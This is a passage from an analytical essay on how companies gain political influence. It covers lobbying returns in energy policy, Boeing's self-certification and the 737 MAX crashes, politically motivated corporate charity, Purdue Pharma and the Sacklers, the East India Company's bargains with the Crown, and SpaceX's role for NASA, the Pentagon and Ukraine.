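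The energy industry lobbied on 460 of the 538 policies. Policies with lobbying on both sides passed most often, at 13.8 per cent, followed by those that only supporters lobbied on, at 8.4 per cent, and those that only opponents lobbied on, at 4.4 per cent. None of the policies that the industry ignored passed. Even policies with only opposition lobbying passed more often than the ignored ones, because lobbyists focus on policies that look likely to pass. A direct comparison of lobbied and unlobbied policies therefore shows little about what lobbying achieves.

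To get around this Kang built a model in which four coalitions (coal, oil and gas, nuclear, renewables) first decide whether to lobby on a policy and then how much to spend. Each policy has some chance π of passing without their lobbying. With lobbying the chance becomes

(π + *F*) / (1 + *F* + *A*),

where *F* stands for the supporters' effort and *A* for the opponents'. To get *F*, raise each supporting coalition's spending in dollars to the power 0.29, add up the results and multiply by 0.0000067. *A* is the same sum for the opponents, multiplied by 0.00016. Kang chose the form of this equation and estimated the numbers from what the coalitions did.

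The exponent of 0.29 means that the returns to lobbying diminish quickly. If a policy starts with no chance of passing and has one coalition behind it and none against it, $1,000 of lobbying raises its chance by 0.005 percentage points. Spending 3,000 times as much, $3 million, increases that effect only tenfold, to 0.05 points. Across all the policies the industry lobbied on, lobbying changed the chance of passage by about 0.05 points on average. Where both sides lobbied, about a fifth of their efforts cancelled out.

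Lobbying nevertheless paid, because the policies were worth so much. Kang estimates that the average policy was worth between about $520 million and $820 million to a coalition. If a policy is worth $500 million, a lobbying campaign that adds 0.05 percentage points to its chances is worth $250,000, and the coal coalition spent an average of only about $290,000 on each policy it lobbied on. The average return was between 137 and 152 per cent, so a dollar spent brought back the dollar and about $1.40 more. That is an excellent return by ordinary standards, but far below the 22,000 per cent.

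Kang's method guarantees part of this result. The model assumes that a coalition lobbies only when it expects to gain more than it spends, so the average return has to be positive, and the data can only determine its size. Kang also infers the values of the policies mostly from how the coalitions behaved. The one outside check uses 27 policies for which the law itself stated how much the government would spend. The average was $736 million, and most of the money was for renewable energy. The model estimated that a directly relevant policy was worth a similar amount, $770 million, to the renewables coalition.

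Investors also seem to think lobbying is profitable. When Congress tightened lobbying rules with the Honest Leadership and Open Government Act of 2007, share prices fell further at companies that spent more on lobbying relative to their size, according to *How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms That Lobby*. This is evidence of what shareholders believed, which could be wrong.

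Kang's estimate also suggests an answer to Tullock's puzzle. Companies may spend little because each extra dollar has so little effect, even though the first dollars pay well. This doesn't explain why so many companies spend nothing. Kang suggests that only certain companies and trade associations may have access to the market for influence, as one would expect if relationships take years to build.

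### Why it is easier to block a law than to pass one

Baumgartner and four colleagues reached a similar view of lobbying in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). They picked 98 policy issues at random, interviewed the main advocates on each side and followed the issues from 1999 to 2002. According to Kang's summary of the book, lobbying in general had very little effect on policy. Baumgartner's team did find a modest link between having more resources and winning, and it held for groups defending the status quo.

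Their main explanation is that a proposal has to survive every stage, from committee to floor votes in two chambers to the president's signature, while opponents need to block it at only one. Suppose a bill has a 60 per cent chance at each of five stages. Its overall chance is about 8 per cent (0.6⁵). If supporters make one stage a certainty, that rises to 13 per cent. If opponents make defeat certain at one stage, it falls to zero.

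Opponents have two further advantages. Officials and the public can attend to only a few subjects at a time, so most proposals fail without anyone having to fight them. Opponents also need only argue that nobody can be sure what the change would do, whereas supporters have to show that it would work.

The interviews and the structure of Congress are better reasons to believe in the advantage of blocking than Kang's estimates are. A typical energy policy had about an 8 per cent chance of passing. Kang's formula implies that $3 million lowers that chance by about 0.1 percentage points when opponents spend it and raises it by a little under 0.05 points when supporters do, so blocking is only about twice as effective. The ratio is about 24 if one compares the best case for each side: $3 million lowers the chance of a policy otherwise certain to pass by 1.19 points, and raises the chance of a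 hopeless one by 0.05 points. The estimate for opponents is also too imprecise to rule out no effect, and Kang reports that the difference may disappear if one assumes a different formula.

The American Clean Energy and Security Act, a 2009 climate bill that never became law, offers some separate support. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* describes research in *Nature Climate Change* which found that lobbying by companies that expected to lose from the bill was significantly more effective than lobbying by companies that expected to gain. This is one case, and researchers chose it partly because it was so prominent.

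The advantage belongs to whichever side prefers the existing rules. An industry that already has a barrier to entry of the kind Stigler described can defend it relatively cheaply. A company in a new field with few rules also benefits, since it only needs Congress to do nothing. But if states start to regulate it and it wants federal preemption, it needs Congress to pass a law, and must win at every stage of the legislative process like any other supporter of a bill.

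All of these studies may miss the cheapest way to block a law, which is to keep it from reaching Congress. Kang's 538 policies had all been introduced. If legislators expect an industry to fight back with advertising and mobilised voters, they may never introduce some proposals, and no lobbying report would record the industry's success.

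## Boeing and Purdue Pharma: favourable regulation and public standing

A company can shape regulation without winning votes in Congress if its regulator depends on it for knowledge. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation safety regulator, depends on American aircraft makers in this way. Before an airliner can carry passengers, the FAA must find that the design meets its safety rules and that each finished aircraft matches the design. The manufacturer's own engineers do much of this work on the FAA's behalf.

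### How Boeing's employees came to certify Boeing's aircraft

Congress openly allowed the head of the FAA to delegate certain matters under the Federal Aviation Act of 1958, according to the Federal Register's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005). In the 1960s, to reduce delays, the agency began letting engineering staff at some repair stations, airlines and manufacturers approve certain design changes. The 2005 rule set up the present programme, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which the FAA authorises a company as a whole. Previously, the FAA had appointed individual engineers at Boeing, who dealt with the agency directly. Under ODA, Boeing chose the members of a special unit, who answered to Boeing managers.

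The FAA (2026) describes this unit as an independent group within Boeing that represents the FAA. Boeing's ordinary engineers supply the data, and the unit decides whether the data show that the aircraft complies with the rules. The aviation blog View from the Wing explains in *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* (2026) that the unit's members legally act for the government while Boeing pays their salaries.

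The case for delegation is strong. According to the blog, Boeing has 40,000 or more engineers, while the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers and has historically assigned fewer than 100 engineers directly to Boeing. To do the work itself, the agency would have to hire many people who know how to build a modern airliner, and most of them learned it at a manufacturer. The weakness of delegation is that an engineer in the unit may have to delay a product that colleagues and managers badly want to sell.

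In October 2018 Congress widened delegation through the FAA Reauthorization Act, which required the agency to delegate fully every function listed in a company's approved procedures manual, unless an inspection or investigation showed that safety and the public interest called for a limit. The FAA could previously keep a task at its discretion, but now it needed such a finding to take one back. Boeing and other manufacturers had lobbied for the change, and the president signed it on 5 October, 24 days before the first 737 MAX crash.

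### What Boeing did not tell the FAA

The FAA granted an amended certificate on 8 March 2017 to the 737 MAX, the twelfth derivative of the 737, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). An amended certificate lets the regulator concentrate on what is new in the design. Boeing was losing orders to a rival Airbus model and wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without expensive simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training.

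The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It relied on one sensor, although the aircraft carried two. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down, and could do so again after the pilots had corrected it.

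MCAS was at first meant for high speeds and could move the tail by only 0.6 degrees at a time. During testing, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Boeing told the FAA staff who were judging whether the aircraft met safety standards about the change, but it did not tell the FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn. Those officials agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

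Boeing also had a warning from a 2012 simulator test, in which a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly and described the outcome as catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that Boeing withheld this result from the FAA, and that Boeing employees authorised to act for the agency knew of it. This is the clearest failure of delegation in the case, because those employees' job was to watch the company for the FAA. Citing the same investigation, the trade site AirInsight (2020) reports that Boeing either dismissed its own staff's concerns about MCAS or did too little about them.

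In October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 crashed thirteen minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people aboard. In March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading had set off MCAS. Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX, costing Boeing billions of dollars.

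In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, and admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one of the two, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. In late 2025 a judge dismissed the criminal case against Boeing after the Justice Department reached a new agreement with the company.

### Tightening delegation and giving it back

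Congress reversed much of its 2018 policy in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that, like MCAS, can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. The FAA regained the power to approve individual members of a company's ODA unit, and the act forbids managers to interfere with the members' work. Before delegating a decision about a critical feature, the FAA must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

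The act also required an outside panel to review Boeing. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Office* lists members from NASA, labour unions, airlines and manufacturers. The panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing's senior managers and the rest of its workforce saw the company's safety culture differently.

Meanwhile the FAA had taken back the task of issuing airworthiness certificates, the final confirmation that an individual aircraft is safe to fly. It stopped Boeing from issuing them for the 737 MAX in November 2019 and, because of production defects, for the 787 in 2022. In 2022 it also renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years instead of the usual five, according to a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025).

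View from the Wing reports that FAA officials tried in August 2023 to let Boeing resume certifying its own jets, and that the Transportation Department's inspector general found no objective criteria behind the attempt. For the 787, the attempt was based on three inspections. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The FAA capped 737 MAX production at 38 jets a month, according to Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787* (2026).

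In May 2025 the FAA nevertheless renewed Boeing's authority for three years, and from September Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternating weeks. The FAA (2025) said this would free its inspectors for other checks. After both sets of inspectors had reported similar findings for eight months, the FAA let Boeing issue all the certificates for both models from 20 July 2026. The business aviation association NBAA (2025) reported that the agency had also widened the programme for the whole industry to include some certification of aviation personnel.

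Having Boeing and the FAA inspect aircraft in alternate weeks was a sensible test for production faults. If Boeing's inspectors had been more lenient, they should have found fewer problems in their weeks, although they knew that the FAA was comparing the results. But the test has little bearing on the failure behind the two crashes, because MCAS was part of the approved design, and a 737 MAX could match that design in every detail and still have the fault. Boeing has regained the right to certify finished aircraft, but the FAA still has to approve the designs of the two MAX models that were awaiting certification.

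### Was the FAA captured?

The Boeing case looks like regulatory capture, but it meets Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof only in part. The public interest is easy to define, because Congress created the FAA to keep flying safe and nobody defends a design in which one bad sensor can repeatedly force an airliner's nose down.

The 2018 law is the best evidence that the industry pushed policy away from the public interest. Manufacturers had lobbied for it, it moved policy in their favour, and Congress changed course two years later. But the FAA had certified the 737 MAX nineteen months before the law existed, so the lobbying for it cannot explain the approval. To blame the approval on industry pressure, a critic would have to show that such pressure produced the 2005 programme, and that the FAA would have caught the fault if its own engineers had done the work. The first may be true, but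 the FAA also had its own reasons to delegate, since it was short of staff.

Boeing's concealment also weakens the case for capture, because a company has less need to deceive a regulator that already serves it. The House investigators' stronger evidence is that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, for instance over protecting the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote that report, so it is not neutral, but career FAA officials had described the episodes. Even on this evidence, the capture would be weak in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because airline passengers are far safer with the FAA than without it.

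Boeing's influence over the FAA came more from the agency's dependence on the company than from regulatory capture. The FAA could not check Boeing's work without Boeing's help, so it learned late what the company had chosen to leave out. A company gains this kind of influence by building complicated products for decades, and AI companies may come to have it over their own regulators. A thief could get it only by buying into such a business.

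### Charity in the right congressional district

Boeing's influence came from work it had to do anyway. Companies can also build goodwill by giving money away, and some of that giving closely follows their political interests. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) uses the tax returns, which list every grant, of large US companies' charitable foundations. It tests whether a foundation gives more in a congressional district when the district's representative becomes more useful to the company.

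Companies name the issues they care about in their lobbying reports, and congressional committees deal with particular issues. If a bank lobbies on credit cards and mortgages, and a representative from Ohio joins the committee that handles both, she goes from covering none of the bank's issues to covering two. Bertrand and colleagues checked whether companies' foundations gave more to charities in a representative's district when that representative covered more of their issues.

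A simple comparison would mislead, because a bank may give generously in the district where it has its headquarters, and all donors may give more to a district after a flood. The study therefore compared each company's gifts to a district with its gifts to the same district at other times, and accounted for anything that changed giving to the whole district in a given year. This isolated the change in giving that coincided with the representative's new committee work.

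Gifts did rise. So did contributions from the companies' PACs, and much more steeply. A 10 per cent increase in the number of issues covered went with about 6.4 per cent more PAC money and 0.4 per cent more charity. To turn this into an estimate, Bertrand and colleagues assumed that PAC contributions are entirely political. If charity were too, it should respond as strongly. The ratio of the two responses is

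0.040 / 0.637 = 0.063,

so they infer that about 6.3 per cent of corporate charity is politically motivated. Applied to the $18 billion that US companies gave in 2014, that is $1.13 billion, or two and a half times what PACs gave to candidates and about 35 per cent of spending on federal lobbying.

Two other patterns suggest that corporate giving follows political influence. When a legislator left Congress, corporate giving in the district fell and later recovered, as one would expect if new legislators have less influence at first. Charities with a politician on the board were more than four times as likely to receive corporate grants as similar charities without one.

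The total is less certain than the pattern. It applies an estimate from the foundations of the largest companies to all corporate giving, and it assumes that a committee seat raises the value of PAC money and charity by the same proportion. If a seat raised the value of PAC money twice as much as that of charity, the political share of charity would double to 12.6 per cent. If it raised the value of charity more, the share would shrink. Some of the pattern could also have an innocent explanation. A company that opens a factory in a district will probably start giving to local charities, and the district's representative then has a reason to seek a committee that matters to the company.

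Most of these cases could have happened without anyone making a bargain. A new clinic lets a representative claim credit with voters, and the company's name on the wall makes the company look generous. Public records list PAC contributions as political money, but a foundation's tax returns list its grants with no sign of a political interest. The grants are also tax-exempt.

Charities can also lend a company their credibility. US agencies must publish proposed rules and consider the public's comments, and officials may trust a comment from a charity more than one from a company that the rule would cost money. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) matched corporate grants with comments on federal rules from 2003 to 2016. In the year after a company gave to a nonprofit, the nonprofit was 76 per cent more likely to comment on the same rule as the company. Its comments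 also resembled the company's more closely than other nonprofits' comments did. When a company and a nonprofit it had funded both commented, the agency's explanation of the final rule was closer to the language of the company's comment.

Bertrand and colleagues consider whether nonprofits change their views for money or companies pay nonprofits that already agree with them to speak up. They lean towards the first explanation, because the same company and nonprofit wrote more similar comments just after a grant than at other times, though a company might give whenever an issue arises on which the two agree. Even then, an official who does not know about the grant is misled, because she takes the comment for independent support. An executive at Monsanto, whose weedkiller Roundup was under attack, wrote that the key was "keeping Monsanto in the background" so that its allies would stay credible.

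### OxyContin's label

Purdue Pharma, a drug company owned by the Sackler family, obtained favourable regulation and had an excellent reputation. Its painkiller OxyContin was a tablet that released oxycodone, a strong opioid, over about twelve hours. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in December 1995. The label included the claim that delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug".

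Purdue had no clinical studies showing this, and anyone who crushed a tablet could get the whole dose at once. The sentence was still very valuable to Purdue because a sales representative could show a worried doctor government-approved text, which doctors trusted more than an advertisement. In 2001, after Purdue had used the sentence for about five years, the FDA removed it and added its strongest kind of warning.

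Curtis Wright, the FDA medical officer who oversaw the review, left the agency in 1997. After a short period at another drug company he joined Purdue, reportedly for nearly $400,000 in his first year. Prosecutors never charged him, and the job does not prove that he and Purdue had an understanding during the review. Drug companies regularly hire people who know how the FDA works. But an official can reasonably expect companies to remember how he treated them, even if neither side says anything. A drug cartel could bribe an official, but it could not openly offer him a well-paid senior medical post.

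### The Sackler name

The Sackler family's giving began long before OxyContin. In 1952 three physician brothers, Arthur, Mortimer and Raymond Sackler, bought the small company that became Purdue. The Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York opened its Sackler Wing in 1978, and Harvard opened its Arthur M. Sackler Museum in 1985. After Arthur died in 1987, his brothers' side of the family bought out his share, so his own side did not profit from OxyContin. Later gifts went to the Louvre, the Guggenheim, Tate and many universities, including Oxford, which opened a Sackler Library in 2001.

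In 2007 Purdue pleaded guilty, through an affiliated company, to misbranding OxyContin. It admitted falsely marketing the drug as less addictive, less open to abuse and less likely to cause withdrawal symptoms than its rivals, according to Reuters' *Purdue Pharma to be sentenced, paving way for opioid settlement* (2026). The penalties came to about $600 million. Three executives pleaded guilty to misdemeanours, but no member of the Sackler family faced charges.

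Museums kept taking the Sackler family's money. London's Serpentine opened a Sackler gallery in 2013, and the Victoria and Albert Museum opened a Sackler Courtyard in 2017, ten years after the plea. One reason may be that the pills did not carry the Sackler name, so few visitors to a Sackler gallery would have known who owned Purdue.

That changed within a few years, more because of publicity than because of the conviction. In the autumn of 2017, magazine articles traced the family's fortune to OxyContin. The photographer Nan Goldin, who had been addicted to the drug, led protests inside the museums from 2018. The Louvre removed the family's name in 2019, the Metropolitan Museum in 2021 and Oxford in 2023. Harvard decided in 2024 to keep Arthur's name, partly because he had died before the drug existed. Under the bankruptcy settlement, family members have agreed not to object when institutions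 remove their names, according to AP (2026).

It is hard to say how much political influence this goodwill brought. Museums have no role in approving drugs, and there is no good evidence that the donations changed any official's decision. But the gifts placed the family among respected donors, which may have made journalists and officials slower to ask where the money came from.

### The second guilty plea and the settlement

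Purdue pleaded guilty again in 2020. It admitted falsely telling the Drug Enforcement Administration that it had an effective programme to keep its pills off the black market. It had also paid doctors through a speakers' programme to prescribe its drugs, and paid an electronic medical records company to send doctors information that encouraged more opioid prescriptions. Prosecutors charged the company but none of its employees or owners.

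Federal judge Madeline Cox Arleo imposed the sentence on 28 April 2026 and called the conduct a "purposeful, intentional and sophisticated crime scheme". The criminal penalties total $5.5 billion, made up of a $3.5 billion fine and $2 billion in forfeiture. The Justice Department will collect only $225 million of this, which leaves more for the states, towns and individuals with claims against Purdue. Arleo apologised on behalf of the government for its failure to protect the public, according to TAG24's *Purdue Pharma sentenced ahead of bankruptcy as judge hears "heartbreaking" testimonies*.

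Those claims took much longer to settle. Purdue filed for bankruptcy in September 2019, and in 2021 a court approved a plan under which the Sacklers would pay $4.3 billion and receive lifetime protection from lawsuits, including lawsuits by states that objected. A higher court threw out the plan that December, as the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Announces Purdue Pharma to Dissolve Today* (2026) recounts. In 2024 the Supreme Court invalidated provisions of a prior settlement, according to KTVU's *$7.4 billion Purdue Pharma, Sackler family opioid settlement now in effect* (2026), and the family then had to offer more.

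The current settlement, worth $7.4 billion, took effect on 1 May 2026. Members of the Sackler family will contribute up to $7 billion over 15 years, and claimants give up the right to sue them only if they accept payment. The family will pay about $1.5 billion in 2026, $500 million in each of the next two years and $400 million in 2029. If the rest arrives in equal yearly amounts and money earns 5 per cent interest, the full $7 billion is worth about $5.4 billion today. Purdue paid the family about $10.7 billion between 2008 and 2018, and the family says nearly half of that went on taxes for the business. If so, the settlement takes roughly what they kept from those years, but not what they may have earned by investing it.

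Family members are still contesting parts of the deal. On 9 October 2026, *Judge Backs Purdue Trusts, Orders Sackler Filings Withdrawn* (Geoghegan, 2026) reported a ruling that some of them had broken the deal's terms by going to state court over a Connecticut property. Later that month, the bankruptcy judge refused to stop the sale of a Greenwich mansion that belongs to the settlement, and did not rule out evicting Richard Sackler, Purdue's former president, and his wife (Colliander, 2026, *Sacklers lyxvilla ska säljas*).

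### When lawful money stops being lawful

When Oxford opened its Sackler Library in 2001, the family's fortune was lawful by any test its staff could have applied. It came from Purdue, a licensed company selling an approved drug. In 2007 Purdue admitted that part of that trade had been fraud. The law had not changed in the meantime, but prosecutors had learned more about what the company did. Anyone who sorts fortunes into lawful and illicit on a given date will therefore count some made by undiscovered fraud as lawful.

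The correction also came after Purdue had used its advantages. Removing a sentence from the label in 2001 did not cancel prescriptions doctors had already written, and the $10.7 billion reached the family after the first guilty plea. Arleo remarked that she had sent drug dealers to prison for selling OxyContin, while those who started the epidemic would serve no prison time. Police could arrest a street dealer for a single sale because the sale was illegal. To convict Purdue, prosecutors had to show what the company knew and what it had told doctors and regulators, and by then it could afford good lawyers.

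A company that never lies to its regulator or its customers has much less to fear from this kind of revision. But officials cannot easily tell such a company from Purdue in 2001, or from an AI-controlled enterprise that had got its start by fraud. Once the fraud is proven, courts can limit what the business does next. Purdue's successor, Knoa Pharma, makes opioids under an independent monitor, and a court order bars it from lobbying, according to the New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James Announces Shutdown of Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma*.

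## The East India Company and SpaceX: companies that governments came to need

Boeing gained influence because its regulator could not check an aircraft without the company's engineers. Governments have also come to need companies for larger things, such as wartime loans, armies abroad and access to space. Officials have to deal with such a company whether or not it gives money to anyone. But a government can do things that no other customer can, such as license a rival, rewrite the law or refuse to pay its debts. The company's influence therefore depends largely on whether the government could get the same thing elsewhere. Whether it could replace the East India Company changed several times in 250 years.

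### A monopoly the Crown could sell twice

Queen Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade from the Cape of Good Hope to the Straits of Magellan. *The East Indian Monopoly and the Transition from Limited Access in England* (Bogart, 2017) treats the charter as a bargain in which the Crown got customs duties, a share of captured ships and a source of emergency loans, and the Company got profits that competition would have reduced. But the Crown could cancel the charter on two years' notice with little justification, so the Company's main protection was having directors with friends at court.

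The early Stuart kings kept the Company's charter but gave other people the same rights. In 1604 James I licensed Sir Edward Michelborne, whose patron was the king's Lord Treasurer, to trade in the Company's territory. In 1617, as king of Scotland, he chartered a Scottish East India Company, and the English one had to help buy out its licence. In 1635 Charles I licensed another group of traders and received £10,000 of its stock. When the Company protested, he answered that the ships were going on a voyage of discovery, and that the Company had neglected to make discoveries.

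Governments also took money from the Company directly. These are the main payments Bogart records up to 1781:

| Date | What the government received | What the Company received |
|---|---|---|
| 1641 | Pepper worth £63,283, on credit | A promise of repayment, about half of which the Crown never kept |
| 1655 | A loan of £50,000 | A new charter in 1657 |
| Early 1660s | Gifts worth £4,000 and a loan of £10,000 | A new charter in 1662 |
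| 1666–1678 | Loans of £270,000 | An end to lawsuits over captured ships, and a charter in 1676 |
| About 1681 | 10,000 guineas, and a promise of as much every New Year's Day | A new charter, and the refusal of a rival group that had raised £1 million |
| 1709 | An interest-free loan of £1.2 million | A monopoly for at least 18 years |
| 1730 | £200,000, and lower interest on its existing debt | A monopoly until at least 1769 |
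| 1744 | A loan of £1 million at 3 per cent | A monopoly until at least 1780 |
| 1781 | £400,000, not all of it paid, and a share of high dividends | A monopoly until at least 1791 |

For most of the seventeenth century the Company offered the government money, which other merchants could also offer. In 1649 a rival group offered the new republican government a loan of £4,000 and the Company offered £6,000. The government recommended that the two merge. The Company's bargains with a government also lasted only as long as that government. When the monarchy returned in 1660, it cancelled the Company's 1657 charter and £65,000 in loans that the Company had made to the republic.

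This insecurity seems to have discouraged investment. In *Policy Risk, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Bogart (2017) found that the Company invested less in years with a new monarch or a change of majority in the House of Commons.

### Bribes, parties and a £2 million loan

The revolution of 1688–89 gave Parliament more power, so the Company now needed friends in the Commons as well as at court, and it had them among the Tories. Its rivals, led by a former director, Thomas Papillion, allied themselves with the Whigs and in 1690 raised £180,000 to influence Parliament. In February 1693 (1692 in the old calendar) the Commons asked William III to dissolve the Company on three years' notice. According to a text from the period reproduced by Linguistic DNA, he replied only that he would consider it.

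The king granted the Company a new charter in 1693, and the Company used it to take independent traders to court. The Commons responded by resolving that all English subjects had an equal right to trade in the East Indies unless an act of Parliament forbade it, which put the value of any royal charter in doubt.

In the spring of 1695 the Commons investigated claims that the Company had spent more than £200,000 to influence King William and MPs. It impeached the Duke of Leeds, one of William's chief ministers, over an alleged bribe of about 5,000 guineas, but a key witness left the country and the trial never took place. The Company had earned its money lawfully, in licensed trade, but its managers had allegedly spent it unlawfully. If bribes helped the Company obtain its 1693 charter, they gained it little, because its monopoly lasted only about five more years.

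The East India Company lost its monopoly on trade with Asia when a rival syndicate openly offered the government a larger loan. War with France had left the government spending £7.9 million in 1697 against tax revenue of £3.3 million. The Company offered to lend £500,000 at 4 per cent. The syndicate offered £2 million at 8 per cent in return for the monopoly. The government accepted the syndicate's offer because it provided four times the money, although the interest would be £160,000 a year, eight times as much as on the Company's loan. An act that Bogart dates to 1697, and most histories to 1698, created a "New" East India Company and allowed the old one to trade only until September 1701.

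Party politics had also turned against the old Company. Bogart counted the MPs who spoke or acted on its affairs. In the parliament of 1690–95, where Tories had a slight majority, they made up 59 per cent of those who acted for the Company and 24 per cent of those who acted against it. In the Whig years from 1695 to 1700, Whigs made up 23 per cent of those who acted for it and 62 per cent of those who acted against it. Bogart counts an MP once for each session in which he acted, so a few persistent members may account for part of the gap. The timing of the old Company's merger with the new one still supports a link to party, because the old Company obtained it in 1701, when the Tories had regained their majority.

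The two companies finished merging in 1709, after Lord Godolphin, the queen's chief minister, settled the terms. According to *Parting Companies*, he showed less interest in saving the Royal African Company, another chartered monopoly under attack in Parliament, and called its managers "a pack of knaves".

The united Company was much safer. The government now owed it £3.2 million, and could end the monopoly only after a fixed term, by repaying the debt and giving three years' notice. In 1730 merchants from London, Bristol and Liverpool offered to provide the money for repayment, but the Commons rejected their petition by 223 votes to 138. After 1744 no government reopened the Company's trading rights before they expired.

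Bogart attributes this security to calmer party politics and better public finances. Tax revenue per head rose by more than 60 per cent between 1690 and 1750, and by the 1750s the government could sell bonds to the public at 3 per cent. During the Seven Years' War (1756–63) it did not force the Company to lend. The Company thus became safer as the government needed its money less, because a government desperate for cash had been willing to sell the monopoly to whoever offered most.

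### Conquest in India and influence in London

The Company gained its power in India through war and conspiracy rather than lobbying. In 1757 its forces under Robert Clive defeated the nawab of Bengal at Plassey, after Clive had conspired with one of the nawab's commanders, and by 1765 the Company controlled Bengal's taxes. It was effectively the government there, though in London it still had to petition ministers and pay for its privileges.

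Money from the conquest nevertheless bought influence in Britain. Men who had made fortunes in India returned and bought seats in Parliament, as was common at the time. In 1773 the Commons found that Clive had acquired £234,000 in Bengal, but it also declared that he had done his country great service and did not punish him. In London, wealth that the Company and its officers had taken by force counted as lawful, partly because the state had chartered the Company and shared in the proceeds. From 1767 the government required the Company to pay it £400,000 a year.

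Those payments, and above all the cost of its wars in India, brought the Company to a financial crisis. In 1773 it had to borrow £1.4 million from the government. Because the Company was the one that needed the loan this time, the government could set conditions. Parliament passed the Regulating Act that year, which appointed a governor-general and council for Bengal, provided for a royal court in Calcutta and required the directors to show ministers their correspondence from India.

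The Company regained much of its bargaining power within a few years. When its charter came up for renewal, Lord North, the prime minister, asked for a loan of £2 million, then £1.4 million, and threatened to end its monopoly. In 1781 he settled for £400,000 and a share of dividends above 8 per cent. The Company did not pay the full £400,000 and also fell behind on its customs duties.

North settled for so little partly because France wanted the Company's territories and had the navy to threaten them. The Company paid for the army that defended them, and no other merchants could have taken over that job. The Company could also hurt ministers in Parliament, where more than 60 MPs represented its interests by the 1780s. In 1783 Charles James Fox proposed a bill to increase government control of the Company. Its directors and shareholders joined the king in defeating the bill in the House of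 Lords, which helped bring down the government. In 1793 a new charter extended the Company's monopoly for twenty years and required it to pay the government £500,000 a year, most of which it did not pay.

### How the Company lost its trade and its territories

In 1813 Parliament opened trade with India to everyone. By then the manufacturers of northern England had grown in number and wealth, and they and their allies had sent 130 petitions against the East India Company's monopoly. Several ministers had also come to believe in free trade.

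Bogart also points to the assassination of Prime Minister Spencer Perceval in May 1812. The election that followed produced a new governing coalition. The Company had 89 MPs just before the assassination and 87 in June 1813, but the share who supported the government fell from 57 to 28 per cent. Its influence had depended on connections with the people in power, and it could lose those without losing seats. Between May 1812 and March 1813 its share price fell a modest 6.4 per cent relative to the Bank of England's, and the petitions could account for some of that.

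The customs figures help to explain why Parliament ended the Company's monopoly on trade with India but left its China monopoly in place until 1833. By 1810 the government no longer depended on revenue from the India trade. The Company's imports other than tea, most of which came from India, supplied 2.9 per cent of government revenue in 1799 but only 0.2 per cent in 1810. Tea from China supplied 4.5 per cent in 1810.

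The Company continued to govern India for the Crown. Much of its Indian army mutinied in 1857, and in 1858, after a long war, Parliament transferred its territories, troops and officials to the Crown. Ministers had supervised the Company's rule since the 1780s, so the state could replace the Company by taking over its staff.

### Why NASA and the Pentagon need SpaceX

SpaceX, the rocket company that Elon Musk founded in 2002, also began as the weaker party. Its first three rockets failed. In December 2008, after one success, NASA gave it a $1.6 billion contract to carry cargo to the International Space Station. In 2014 SpaceX sued the US Air Force for buying launches from a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin without competition, and the next year the Air Force certified it to compete. Lawful wealth made it safer to sue. A court case can expose a company's finances, which would be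 a serious risk for a company built on stolen money.

NASA had reason to want more than one supplier. After it retired the Space Shuttle in 2011, it had to buy seats on Russian spacecraft to send astronauts to the International Space Station. In 2014 it hired two companies to carry them, Boeing for $4.2 billion and SpaceX for $2.6 billion. SpaceX flew its first astronauts in 2020. Boeing's capsule first carried a crew in June 2024, but it had thruster faults and helium leaks, so NASA brought it back empty. The two astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

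The Pentagon also spreads its orders, but SpaceX gets the most. In April 2025 the Pentagon divided 54 planned national security launches among three companies. SpaceX got 28, worth about $5.9 billion, while the Boeing and Lockheed Martin venture got 19 and Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin got seven. SpaceX had won most of its position by launching more often and more cheaply than its competitors, before Musk became a major political donor.

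### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX also runs Starlink, a network of satellites that provides internet access. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a cyberattack disrupted a satellite service that Ukraine's army used. Ukraine's government asked Musk for help, and he switched Starlink on within hours. Ukrainian forces soon relied on it for communications at the front and for flying drones.

This gave a private citizen a say in military operations. In September 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, for a naval drone attack on the Russian fleet. He said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Reuters reported in 2025 that he had also ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during a counteroffensive in autumn 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

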